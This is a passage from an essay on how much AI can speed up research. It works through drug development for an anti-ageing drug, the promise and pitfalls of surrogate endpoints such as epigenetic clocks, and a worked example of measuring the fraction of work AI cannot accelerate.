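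Learning could greatly reduce the need for instructions. Suppose the chance that the nth decision needs an instruction is 1 in n. A task of 5,000 decisions then needs about nine instructions, compared with 1,500 if 30 percent of decisions always need one. But if the person still spends 0.05 units inspecting each result, inspection takes 250 units, and doubles when the task doubles. So learning removes most of the effort, but effort stops growing in proportion to the task only if inspection becomes automatic too.

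The model covers mental effort only. Liang leaves out laboratory work, clinical trials and approvals, which would come on top.

### A drug to slow ageing

A drug to slow human ageing would be among the hardest drugs to develop faster, because researchers would have to wait to see whether people who took it fell ill or died later than they otherwise would have. Suppose its development programme looks like the ten-year one in the earlier example, except that Phase 3 takes six years instead of two.

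The hope is to replace the long wait with a biomarker, a measurable sign of what is happening in the body. One candidate is the epigenetic clock, which estimates a person's biological age from chemical tags on their DNA. When a trial uses such a measurement in place of the outcome that patients care about, it is called a surrogate endpoint. The table assumes that regulators would accept a marker that responds within a year:

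| Stage | Years now | AI makes design 100 times faster | The same, with a one-year marker in Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Animal tests | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Phase 1 and Phase 2 trials | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Phase 3 trial | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Review | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 11.03 | 6.03 |
| Speedup | – | 1.27 | 2.32 |

The marker lowers f from 79 to 43 percent and saves more than AI design does. It could also help researchers choose a dose or drop a bad candidate early.

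But the first drug can't skip the long trial, because at least one six-year trial has to measure both the marker and health to show that changing one changes the other. A marker also can't reveal harms that appear only after five years of use. Regulators could let people take the drug while the long trial continues, as CEPI proposes for vaccines. But waiting in a pandemic leads to deaths within weeks, so people then have more reason to accept the risk than healthy people who might take a drug for decades.

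A marker that predicts an outcome well can still mislead, because changing the marker may not change the outcome. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took either of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

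Surrogates fail at different rates in different fields. In cancer medicine, *Cancer Drugs Approved on the Basis of a Surrogate End Point and Subsequent Overall Survival* (Kim and Prasad, 2015) followed up 36 US approvals from 2008 to 2012 that rested on measures such as tumour shrinkage. After several years, trials had shown longer survival for 5 and no improvement for 18, and the effect on survival was unknown for the other 13. Some of the 18 may still have helped patients in other ways, so these results don't quite amount to a failure rate of one half, but they are poor support for treating a surrogate as equivalent to the outcome.

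Surrogates have also worked very well. The amount of HIV in a patient's blood proved a good guide to the course of the disease. Hill and Stein describe how saquinavir, the first drug of its type against the virus, reached patients in about six years instead of the usual 10 to 15, after trials showed large falls in the amount of virus. HIV causes AIDS, so a drug that removes the virus attacks the cause. Nobody has shown that the chemical tags in an epigenetic clock cause ageing to the same degree, and a drug might change the tags without changing much else.

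### Measuring f again

These cases suggest treating f as a measurement with a date on it. Consider an invented project that takes 100 weeks. Half of that time is thinking, which AI makes 100 times faster, and the other half is laboratory tests. At this point f is 50 percent, and the project can finish at most twice as fast. Then a prediction tool becomes good enough to do most of the screening by computer, which moves 40 weeks of tests to the part that AI speeds up:

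| Method | Weeks AI speeds up | Weeks it does not | f | Limit (1/f) | Weeks the project takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 50 | 50% | 2 | 50.5 |
| Predictions replace 40 weeks of tests | 90 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 10.9 |
| The same, plus 5 weeks of checking predictions | 90 | 15 | 15% | 6.7 | 15.9 |
| The same, with the checking done during the tests | 90 | 10 | 10% | 10 | 10.9 |

The new method cuts f, the fraction of the work that AI can't speed up, from 50 to 10 percent. This raises the maximum speedup from 2 to 10 and shortens the project by almost 40 weeks. With the old method, making AI another ten times faster would have saved about three days.

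The percentages in the table are shares of the original 100 weeks. The tests take 92 percent of the new total, and that is the figure to use when deciding whether to buy faster AI, which could now shorten the project by less than a week. It doesn't show whether another change of method could shorten the tests.

A useful measurement would time similar projects from start to finish before and after each change, including checking and repeated work, and record which steps were on the critical path. Knowing what a new tool can do isn't enough to determine f after a change, as AlphaFold's users showed by running more experiments. If the laboratory in the example did not trust the predictions and tested half of the screened candidates anyway, it would add back 20 weeks of tests. Then f would be 30 percent, and the limit would be 3.3.
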